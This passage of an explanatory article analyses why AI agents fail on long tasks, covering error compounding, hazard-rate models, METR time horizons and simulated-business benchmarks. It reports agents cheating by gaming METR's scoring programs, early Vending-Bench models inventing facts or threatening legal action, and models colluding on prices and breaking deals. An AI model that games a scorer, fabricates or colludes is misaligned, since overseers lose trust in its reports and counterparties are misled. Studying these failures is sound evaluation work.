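| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

For p close to 1, ln(p) is approximately −(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length. At 50% success, raising accuracy from 90% to 90.5% adds less than half a step, while raising it from 99% to 99.5% adds 69 steps. The illusion in the title of Sinha and colleagues' paper is that progress from 99% to 99.5% to 99.75% on a test of single steps seems to be slowing, even though the length of task the model can complete doubles each time.

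By this formula, GPT-5's 2,176 steps at 80% success correspond to about one error in 10,000 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet's 432 steps to about one in 1,900. For Qwen3-32B without reasoning, the formula gives an average accuracy of at most 95.5% per turn, even though its first turn was almost always right.

Repeating each step and taking the majority answer can also lower the error rate. If a model with p = 0.99 does every step three times and its mistakes are independent, p rises to 0.9997, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to about 2,300. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) used this kind of voting on elementary arithmetic to work through MD5, a standard checksum algorithm, in 196 dependent tool calls. If each call were right 99% of the time, only 14% of such runs would be free of error. But voting barely helped Gemma3-12B in the running-sum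 test, presumably because the model tended to repeat the same mistakes.

### When one mistake leads to another

The formula assumes that p stays constant, but in the running-sum test turn accuracy fell over successive turns. The cause might have been the growing context or the model's own mistakes within it. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written, varied the share of wrong totals among them, and measured accuracy on turn 100.

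When the history contained no errors, smaller models still did worse on turn 100 than on turn 1, so length alone hurts performance somewhat. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. But the more wrong totals the history contained, the worse every model did, including the largest. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and another wrong answer is likely to follow a series of wrong answers.

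Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. For models without reasoning, deleting all but the latest turns from the context helped, though this works only when the latest total contains everything the model needs. Asking the Gemma3 models to recheck their totals helped at first but used up their context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking.

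Self-conditioning begins only after a mistake, so it can change the result only on tasks where a later correct step could still rescue the run. From descriptions of failed agent runs, Sinha and colleagues estimate that about 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of research questions), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on the household tasks of ALFWorld resemble self-conditioning. This is weaker evidence than the edited histories, since an agent can also repeat an action because it has no better idea.

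*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) proposes a "stickiness ratio" to measure how an error at one step affects the chance of an error at the next in ordinary agent runs. The ratio is the chance of an error after a wrong step divided by the chance of an error after a correct one. A ratio of 1 means that a wrong step does not make the next one more likely to be wrong.

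Researchers have also inferred dependence between errors from success rates alone, which is riskier. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long. If errors were independent, the success rate on the longer tasks would be 0.758⁴, or 33%. The paper takes the shortfall as a sign that errors cluster, but clustering alone would raise the rate above 33%, because the same number of errors would fall into fewer runs and leave more runs free of them. The lower rate suggests instead that the longer tasks were harder per step or that the model got worse as it went on.

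### Ord's half-life

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, therefore replaced steps with time in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a skilled human would need for the task. The agent's own speed does not matter. If the failure rate is λ per minute, the chance of completing a task of length t is

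S(t) = e^(−λt).

The length at 50% success is T₅₀ = −ln(0.5)/λ, and the length at 80% success is T₈₀ = −ln(0.8)/λ. When one is divided by the other, λ cancels out:

T₈₀ / T₅₀ = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.322.

On this account, T₅₀, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, is a half-life like that of a radioactive element. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two such days in a row. The task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of its T₅₀, however capable the agent is. An agent with a T₅₀ of one hour would reach 90% success only on tasks of 9 minutes or less, and 99% only on tasks of 52 seconds or less.

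Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. He found that the half-life curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable number. But METR measured a ratio of about 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts the 80% lengths of AI models at a quarter to a sixth of their 50% lengths. Human success also fell more slowly than a half-life implies. People completed about half of the 90-minute tasks, so a half-life would predict about 0.4% success on 12-hour tasks, but they completed over 20%.

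### Falling and rising failure rates

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change with time:

S(t) = exp(−(t/c)^κ).

Here c sets the time scale. The hazard rate is constant if κ = 1, as Ord proposed, falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. In February 2026, Ord accepted this finding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and abandoned the constant rate.

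The change matters most for high reliability. The table compares two imaginary agents, both with a 50% length of one hour.

| Success rate | Task length at constant rate (κ = 1) | Task length at falling rate (κ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 50% | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 25% | 2 hours | 3 hours 10 minutes |

When failures are concentrated early, an agent does worse on short tasks and better on long ones than a constant failure rate would predict. The ratio T₈₀/T₅₀ becomes 0.322^(1/κ), or 0.15 for κ = 0.6 and 0.24 for κ = 0.8, which is closer to METR's measurements. But according to Ord, METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and its estimate of the task length that agents can complete with 99% reliability is twenty times as long. There is not enough data to choose between the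 two curves, so nobody knows what that length is for current agents.

A falling curve also does not show that the failure rate falls during a task. The curve could fall because an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 4 hours on the rest.

| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 25% | 84% | 55% |
| 2 hours | 6% | 71% | 38% |
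| 4 hours | 0.4% | 50% | 25% |

If every task had the same half-life, a success rate of 55% at one hour would fall to 30% at two hours and 9% at four. The actual average falls more slowly because nearly all the successes on long tasks are on easy ones. The failure rate therefore seems to decline, although it is constant within every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no Weibull curve or curve of METR's type, however precisely measured, can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

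Repeated runs of the same task give more information. In the example, two independent runs of a one-hour task both succeed 6% of the time on hard tasks and 71% on easy ones, or 38% overall. This equals the success rate of one run on two-hour tasks because, when the failure rate is constant during a task, two runs carry the same total risk as one run of double length. A single run reaches that risk on a task less than twice as long if the rate rises during the task, and more than twice as long if it falls. Zhao compares success in pairs of runs with success in single runs to find how much longer a task must be for one run to succeed as often as both runs in a pair.

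The method gave no clear sign of a falling rate for any model in METR's data. In the older of two data releases, it pointed to a rising rate for all five leading models, even when Zhao compared only runs started at different times. (Runs started together might fail together for a shared technical reason, which would look like a rising rate.) In the newer release, it pointed to a rising rate for only three of the five leading models that allowed this comparison, and for none when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually been timed on.

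The method assumes that hard and easy tasks are equally common at every length, and that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one. If long tasks are harder per minute, the method would give the same result. Zhao's evidence is enough to reopen the question that Ord had settled in Hamilton's favour, but to settle it against Hamilton, evaluators would have to test the same task at several lengths.

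*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) recorded failures minute by minute within a single task, in which a model had to resist eating something for about 20 minutes of simulated time. GPT-4o-mini's failure rate stayed low and nearly flat. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite failed mostly in the first two or three minutes, and Llama-3.1-8B failed both early and late. The task tests restraint more than carrying out a plan, but the results suggest that failure rates may change over time differently in different models.

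### What recovery does to the curve

The compounding formula assumes that any error makes the run fail. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* counts a step as an error if it is wrong on the evidence available at the time and leads away from every path to a solution, but a later step can still return the run to such a path. If an agent immediately repairs a share r of its errors, only (1 − p)(1 − r) of its steps do lasting damage, so success still falls exponentially with length, but more slowly. At 99% accuracy per step, repairing nine errors in ten raises the length at which the agent succeeds half the time from 69 steps to 693, the same gain as cutting the error rate tenfold.

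The shape also changes when repair takes time. Suppose an agent on course goes wrong with probability e on each step, and an agent that has gone wrong gets back on course with probability r. The share of agents on course eventually settles at r/(e + r), where as many agents go wrong as recover on each step. With e = 1% and r = 10%, about 91% of agents are on course after either 500 or 5,000 steps. Without repair, fewer than 1% would still be on course after 500 steps.

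Some errors cannot be undone, such as a payment to the wrong person. If one error in ten is permanent, the success rate in this example drops quickly to about 90% and then declines slowly, reaching 50% after about 660 steps. Most of the early drop comes from agents that have made an error but will later recover. This makes the failure rate appear to fall during the task, so recovery is another possible explanation of Hamilton's result.

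How quickly an agent recovers from an error also depends on whether anything alerts it. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) uses a model like the one above, but with separate recovery rates for malformed commands, which the software rejects, and well-formed but mistaken commands, which run without warning.

Measured recovery rates vary widely. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), agents whose work failed a check corrected it within seven further checks 87.9% of the time on smaller workloads and 73.0% of the time on workloads about sixteen times as large. If recovery becomes less likely as a task grows, the curve bends down again. *SecondChance* (2026) started agents from 129 points at which a run already contained an error. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16% of runs unaided and in 27% when it received a repair plan. Part of the difference comes from how recovery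 is defined. *SecondChance* requires more than correcting the error, and in one of its environments 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left the original error in place.

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested whether agents that operate ordinary computer programs could recover when they took over from their own failed runs, up to 25 steps after the original mistake. Agents that recognised the problem recovered more often than those that did not, but still rarely. The damage became easier to see as it spread, but by then the screenshot that showed its cause could have dropped out of the agent's context.

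In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues traced the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. These figures understate how often agents recover, since a run that recovered fully would not be among the failures. Another limitation is that a language model annotated the runs, although the researchers compared some of its annotations with human labels.

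Developers can build recovery into the harness. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context and the state of its environment at intervals, so that the agent can retry from an earlier point with information from the failed attempt. This raised success rates on long engineering tasks. But Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 runs. In 56 runs, in their view, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

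## Task length in human working time

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Ord used the same unit for his half-life. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure, which has become the best-known evidence that AI systems are improving at long tasks. METR's figures rise from a few minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. It is much less clear how much of that rise comes from better planning.

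METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a summary for general readers, explains why METR measures task length in human working time. Agents often seemed to have the skills for each step but to struggle to string many steps together. If so, they should fail more often on longer tasks, and METR found that the time a task takes humans strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it.

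### From human times to a horizon

METR first combines three collections of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, to cover a wide range of lengths. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no single test was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The short end consists of 66 single-step tasks that take a developer between 1 and 30 seconds. The long end is RE-Bench, a set of research problems on which most experts make some progress in 8 hours. The third collection, HCAST, supplies the rest.

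Each task has to be one coherent piece of work. According to METR's web page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes 2 hours and another 8, the task counts as 4 hours long (√(2 × 8)). Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

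Next, METR puts the model into a harness, adjusts the set-up on a few practice tasks and runs the agent six times on every test task. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated or ran out of tokens. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)^β).

Here p(t) is the AI system's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The fit determines two numbers, the 50% horizon T₅₀ and the slope β, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR defines the 80% horizon as the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

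The result is measured in human working time, not in how long an agent works. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete.

### The curve for Claude Opus 4.6

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic released in February 2026, as about 12 hours at 50%. Secondhand reports put its 80% horizon at about 70 minutes, a figure that deserves less trust. Together the two numbers fix the slope. At 80% the odds of success are 4 to 1, so

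(T₅₀/T₈₀)^β = 4, and β = ln(4) / ln(720/70) ≈ 0.59.

Doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of success by 2^(−0.59), or 0.66, a drop of about a third. The table compares this curve with the half-life model, which assumes a constant failure rate, for the same 50% horizon.

| Human time | Success on the fitted curve | Success at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | 90% | 98% |
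| 70 minutes | 80% | 93% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 79% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 25% |
| 48 hours | 30% | 6% |

The 80% horizon is only about 0.10 times the 50% horizon, whereas a constant failure rate predicts 0.32 times, which would put the 80% horizon at nearly 4 hours. Success therefore depends much less on task length than the half-life model implies. The AI model fails some short tasks and completes some very long ones.

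One likely reason is that tasks of equal length differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had had a 50% chance of success on every such task, six runs would all have had the same result on only about 3% of them (2 × 0.5⁶). So a 50% success rate at a given length does little to predict whether a model will succeed on any particular task of that length.

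### Values, revisions and the trend

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, in many cases because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat. The revision substantially changed the estimated time horizons of some models.

| Model | Original suite (minutes) | Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) | Confidence interval for 1.1 |
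|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 1.6–7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

METR also changed the software that runs the agents. On the original tasks, this change alone raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured task length from 122 minutes to 164 and lowered o3's from 94 to 78, so differences of that size between two models mean little.

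Because old models moved down and recent ones up, the trend became steeper. How steep it is depends on the first year included.

| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| from 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| from 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

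The newer figure for the full period still uses the original estimates for models from before 2023. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and concludes that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the suite.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The latest values in the January table are therefore probably somewhat too high. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours".

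Measuring tasks in human working time may account for part of the speed-up in horizon growth after 2023. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had horizons near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range, where a small gain in ability could carry a successor across most of it. But growth continued beyond 30 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes that November, a doubling about every 113 days.

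The human times may also be inaccurate. Nathan Witkin, a critic of the measure, objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, estimated how much such problems matter. If the human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out when it averages the times, would raise horizons by 28–47%. Doubling times, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon estimate, but the reanalysis could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short and the true growth has been faster.

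### Why the measure is at its ceiling

To locate the 50% point, METR needs both tasks that a model usually completes and tasks it usually fails, and it has run short of tasks that models usually fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take people 8 hours or more, and METR had measured human times for 5 of them. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 tasks take 16 hours or more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the enlarged suite nearly saturated.

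The shallow curve worsens the effect of the shortage. With the slope derived above for Claude Opus 4.6, raising the success rate on 12-hour tasks from 50% to 60% would double the horizon. A few lucky runs on a few tasks can raise the success rate by that much. METR's 95% confidence intervals are therefore wide, running from 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview.

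Claude Opus 4.6 appeared two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had more than twice its horizon, which many people took as a sign of sudden acceleration. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that nobody can tell whether that acceleration is real or a statistical artefact. He quotes METR's David Rein, who wrote that when METR calls the measurement extremely noisy, "we really mean it". Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally either, although it persuaded her that her January forecast was too conservative. Since May, METR has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

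The task suite has more room to measure horizons at higher success rates, because those horizons are shorter. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, makes this point about Mythos Preview in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. The technology writer Ramez Naam gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours, a length at which the suite has many more tasks. But METR cannot go much higher than 80%, because measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and a handful of broken ones could ruin the estimate. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so, which is a reasonable but untested guess.

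METR responded to the shortage on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite and reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The added tasks extend the range the suite can measure, but their lengths are estimates, so the human times at the top of that range remain uncertain.

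### From 11.3 to over 270 hours

METR's estimates of the horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it evaluated in June 2026, ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending mostly on how it scored cheating. In working time, that range runs from about a day and a half to nearly seven weeks. The gap is four and a half doublings, or about 20 months of progress at the pace since 2023.

An agent cheats when it gets a passing score without doing the intended work, for example by finding the answer the scoring program checks against. METR searches for such runs by hand, with keywords and with language models. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. These decisions hardly affect a model's time horizon unless the model cheats often.

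The horizon is lower if runs with cheating count as failures and higher if they count as successes. The effect is large because the curve is so shallow. If Sol's curve had the slope derived above for Claude Opus 4.6, a horizon of 11.3 hours would correspond to 45% success on 16-hour tasks, and a horizon of 270 hours to 84%. Cheating in four out of ten runs on such tasks would be enough to account for the whole difference between the two horizons. The suite has only thirty runs on tasks of 16 hours or longer, six for each of five tasks.

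Neither way of scoring measures what Sol could do. An agent that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly, so counting the run as a failure probably understates its capability. Counting it as a success credits the agent with days of engineering work for finding a flaw in the scoring. METR could also leave these runs out, but if the agent cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining tasks will be the easier ones and the horizon will again be too long. The scores mix capability with propensity, in this case the tendency to take a forbidden shortcut. METR did not regard its June figures as robust.

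A better estimate would require closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks, or telling the agent which shortcuts are forbidden and checking that it obeys. Even then, reviewers have to decide which optimizations are legitimate. Metavert mentions cases from January 2026 in which evaluators penalized agents for aiming at a stated score threshold, although the agents had followed their instructions.

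### Is a long task a test of planning?

A task may take a person a long time because it is laborious, without needing any foresight. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises METR's care in building its tasks but calls it a flawed premise to measure difficulty by human time. One task he describes is to write a program that processes payments from different time zones and in different currencies without recording any twice. Experts took 23 hours and 37 minutes on average. The specification is 3,000 words long, and the program has to handle many special cases. Some of the experts' time surely went into designing the program, but much of it must have gone into reading the rules and getting each one right.

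METR's requirement that a task be one coherent piece excludes work that people could divide among themselves, but it doesn't exclude all drudgery. A bookkeeper who reconciles a year of accounts by hand, carrying each day's closing balance to the next, can't easily divide the work, yet she has nothing to plan. The shop owner's decision about her landlord's offer takes perhaps an hour, and to get it right she has to work out what her bank balance will be in week 24, but the accounts are a far longer task by METR's measure.

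Human working time also doesn't show how many steps an agent takes. METR says agents are faster largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a whole program at once where a person would build it piece by piece, and they have less to look up. A task that takes a person four hours may therefore require a short chain of decisions from the model, and an apparently longer horizon may be partly due to knowledge that shortens the chain.

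Making fewer errors per step and recovering from them better also let a model complete longer tasks, even when it is given the plan. A model could therefore double its time horizon several times without looking any further ahead when it chooses an action. Evaluators could test for this by comparing tasks that take people equally long but differ in how much early choices constrain later ones. If models did equally well whether those constraints were weak or strong, human time would be a fair measure of planning too.

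METR replies that its typical task of several hours is to repair a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Such a task requires the agent to keep track of what it has learned and change its plan, which is a large part of execution as Ghallab and colleagues describe it.

METR's researchers acknowledged from the start that the suite also lacks other parts of long-term planning. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes their list of differences between the tasks and real work. No task involves other agents, few require the careful use of a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake. The suite therefore provides little evidence about two parts of Shevlane and colleagues' definition, adapting to adversaries and managing without much trial and error. Few of its tasks would involve anything like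 the shop owner's main difficulty, which is making 60,000 euros last until she opens.

A model that reliably repairs large programs has shown persistence and some ability to revise a plan, whatever else helped it, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that we learn almost nothing of substance from the measure. But the time horizon combines knowledge, accuracy, recovery and foresight, and METR's data do not show how much each contributes.

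### Clean tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program scores the results. METR gives three warnings about applying the horizon to ordinary jobs. First, the people it timed were new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new employee or freelancer two hours, and an experienced colleague might need far less time. Second, the tasks are mostly about software, and horizons in other fields can be very different. Third, most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

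OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) indicates how large the gap may be. It estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on 46% of its researchers' tasks that required two to four hours of human work, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of those that required four to eight hours, up from 13%. The October results imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, whereas METR had estimated a horizon of 16 hours or more for Mythos Preview that spring.

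The two sets of results agree on the effect of task length. Doubling the length, from the shorter to the longer of OpenAI's two groups, reduces the odds of success by a little over a third, about the same as on the curve for Claude Opus 4.6. Human time therefore seems to predict failure in real research much as it does in METR's suite, though success rates start far lower. Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its finished models.

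Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's numbers should not be read as a forecast of what agents can do at work. He estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal tasks, after adjusting in the agents' favour for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes for Google's. Estimates based on METR's measure were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He acknowledges that experts familiar with a project could work up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, which would explain much of the gap, but not all of it.

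Naam's comparison also has a weakness, because METR did not measure those longer horizons. He derives them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, using a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Some of the discrepancy may come from that extrapolation. His argument that tests a program can score favour well-defined tasks over messy real work is stronger.

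METR's November update comes closer to such work by including tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the designs useful, although they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the change and was not surprised by the results. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

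## Simulated businesses and unfamiliar games

Simulated businesses add a limited budget and lasting consequences for early mistakes, which METR's tasks mostly lack. The evaluator gives a model some money and a company to run, then scores it by how much money is left after a year or more of simulated time. Most models lose money, although a few multiply it. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, tests whether a model can discover the rules and the goal.

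### A vending machine for a year

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson introduced Vending-Bench in 2025. In it, an agent runs a simulated vending machine. No single decision is hard, so the main difficulty is staying coherent over a long run. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the early models fell into loops of failure from which they rarely recovered. Some invented facts or threatened legal action.

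Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, has since released a harder version, Vending-Bench 2. Each run covers a full simulated year, and the score is the average of five runs (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the rules, the agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day and goes bankrupt if it misses ten days of payments. It looks for suppliers online and bargains with them by email. Some suppliers demand unreasonable prices or try to switch the goods, and deliveries can come late. Sales depend on the price, the day, the season and the weather. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, but the agent's context holds only 69,000 tokens, so it has to rely on notes and reminders.

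*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 averaged about $5,700 in this version. In a newer version, several models run competing machines and can email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The two models' figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different versions. The competition tests adaptation to adversaries who react, which Shevlane and colleagues' definition requires and few other tests include.

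### A start-up with dishonest clients

The YC-Bench paper argues that Vending-Bench gives feedback too quickly, since an agent that sets a wrong price sees sales fall the next day. In YC-Bench, an agent spends a simulated year running a start-up with $200,000 and eight employees, whom it cannot replace. It earns money by accepting tasks from six clients and finishing them before their deadlines. If it misses a deadline, it earns nothing for the task and pays a penalty of 35% of the advertised fee. Each completed task builds trust with the client, which can eventually halve the work that later tasks require. It also builds prestige, which gives access to better-paid tasks. However, completing a task also raises the salaries of the employees who worked on it.

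About a third of the clients are traps. They pay well, but once the agent accepts a task, the simulator at least triples the work, so the deadline is nearly impossible to meet. The agent can identify these clients only from its record of failures. It sees only the last 20 turns and its own notes file, so it soon loses any lesson it does not write down.

He and colleagues ran 12 models on three seeds each (a seed is a number that fixes the simulator's random events). Claude Opus 4.6 ended with $1.27 million on average, GLM-5 with $1.21 million and GPT-5.4 with more than $1 million. None of the other nine consistently finished above the starting $200,000, though two made a profit on average. The other seven lost money. The best models concentrated early on one or two clients, whose tasks then became shorter. Half the models accepted tasks from dishonest clients more often than if they had chosen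 at random, and He and colleagues attribute 47% of the bankruptcies to this failure.

They also say that using the notes file was the strongest predictor of success. The three best models wrote many notes, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote notes more often than GLM-5 and still went bankrupt on two of its three seeds.

### How one run went wrong

On turn 7 of one run, Sonnet 4.6 wrote two sensible rules in its notes. The first was to check that a task's work divided by the employees' combined speed was less than the time available, and the second was to do one task at a time. On turn 8 it accepted four tasks without inspecting any of them.

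This was costly because employees who work on several tasks split their time. Suppose the eight employees together complete 32 units of work an hour, and each of the four tasks takes 800 units and is due 60 working hours after the agent accepts it. If the agent accepts each task only when the last is finished, each takes 25 hours and meets its deadline. If the agent accepts all four at once and the employees split their time evenly, each task advances by 8 units an hour and takes 100 hours, so all four are late.

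The test's default settings also leave little room for such failures. With average employees and average tasks, the company earns roughly what it pays in salaries, nearly $50,000 a month. To make a profit, an agent has to choose better tasks or build up trust and prestige. A failed task builds neither, so later tasks take longer or pay less than they otherwise would.

Sonnet later had about seven tasks open at a time, with a peak of 16. Seven of its 17 failed tasks would have succeeded if all eight employees had worked on each. In three others, it had assigned people with the wrong skills, and in two it had gone back to dishonest clients without ever recording their dishonesty. It also stopped updating its notes, which still listed its funds as $152,000 when the balance fell to −$3,000.

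He and colleagues see a gap between reasoning and execution, because the model worked out the right rule and then broke it. Their own instructions may have contributed, since they told every agent to "Run multiple tasks concurrently when possible", which contradicts Sonnet's rule. But the same instructions explained that employees split their time, and no other model averaged more than 2.5 open tasks. It is also unclear from the record how much of the loss resulted from turn 8. To find out, an evaluator would have to restart the run from that turn with only one task accepted and compare the results.

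### When investments pay back late

In CEO-Bench, the agent runs a software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers, and it can query a database of 19 tables. It cannot see how satisfied customers are, what they would pay or what the competitor plans, so it has to infer these things from sales, cancellations and posts on a simulated social network. During the run, customers' tastes drift, the economy rises and falls, and the competitor occasionally catches up with part of the agent's product improvements.

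Chen, Narasimhan and Liu ran 16 models three times each and ranked them by their best run. The table shows some of the results.

| System | Cash at the end of the best run | Runs that went bankrupt | Average days survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 | 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 | 378 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 of 3 | 500 |
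| GPT-5.5 | $0.03 million | 2 of 3 | 401 |
| Grok 4.20 | none | 3 of 3 | 36 |
| Fixed rules without a model | $15.76 million | – | 500 |

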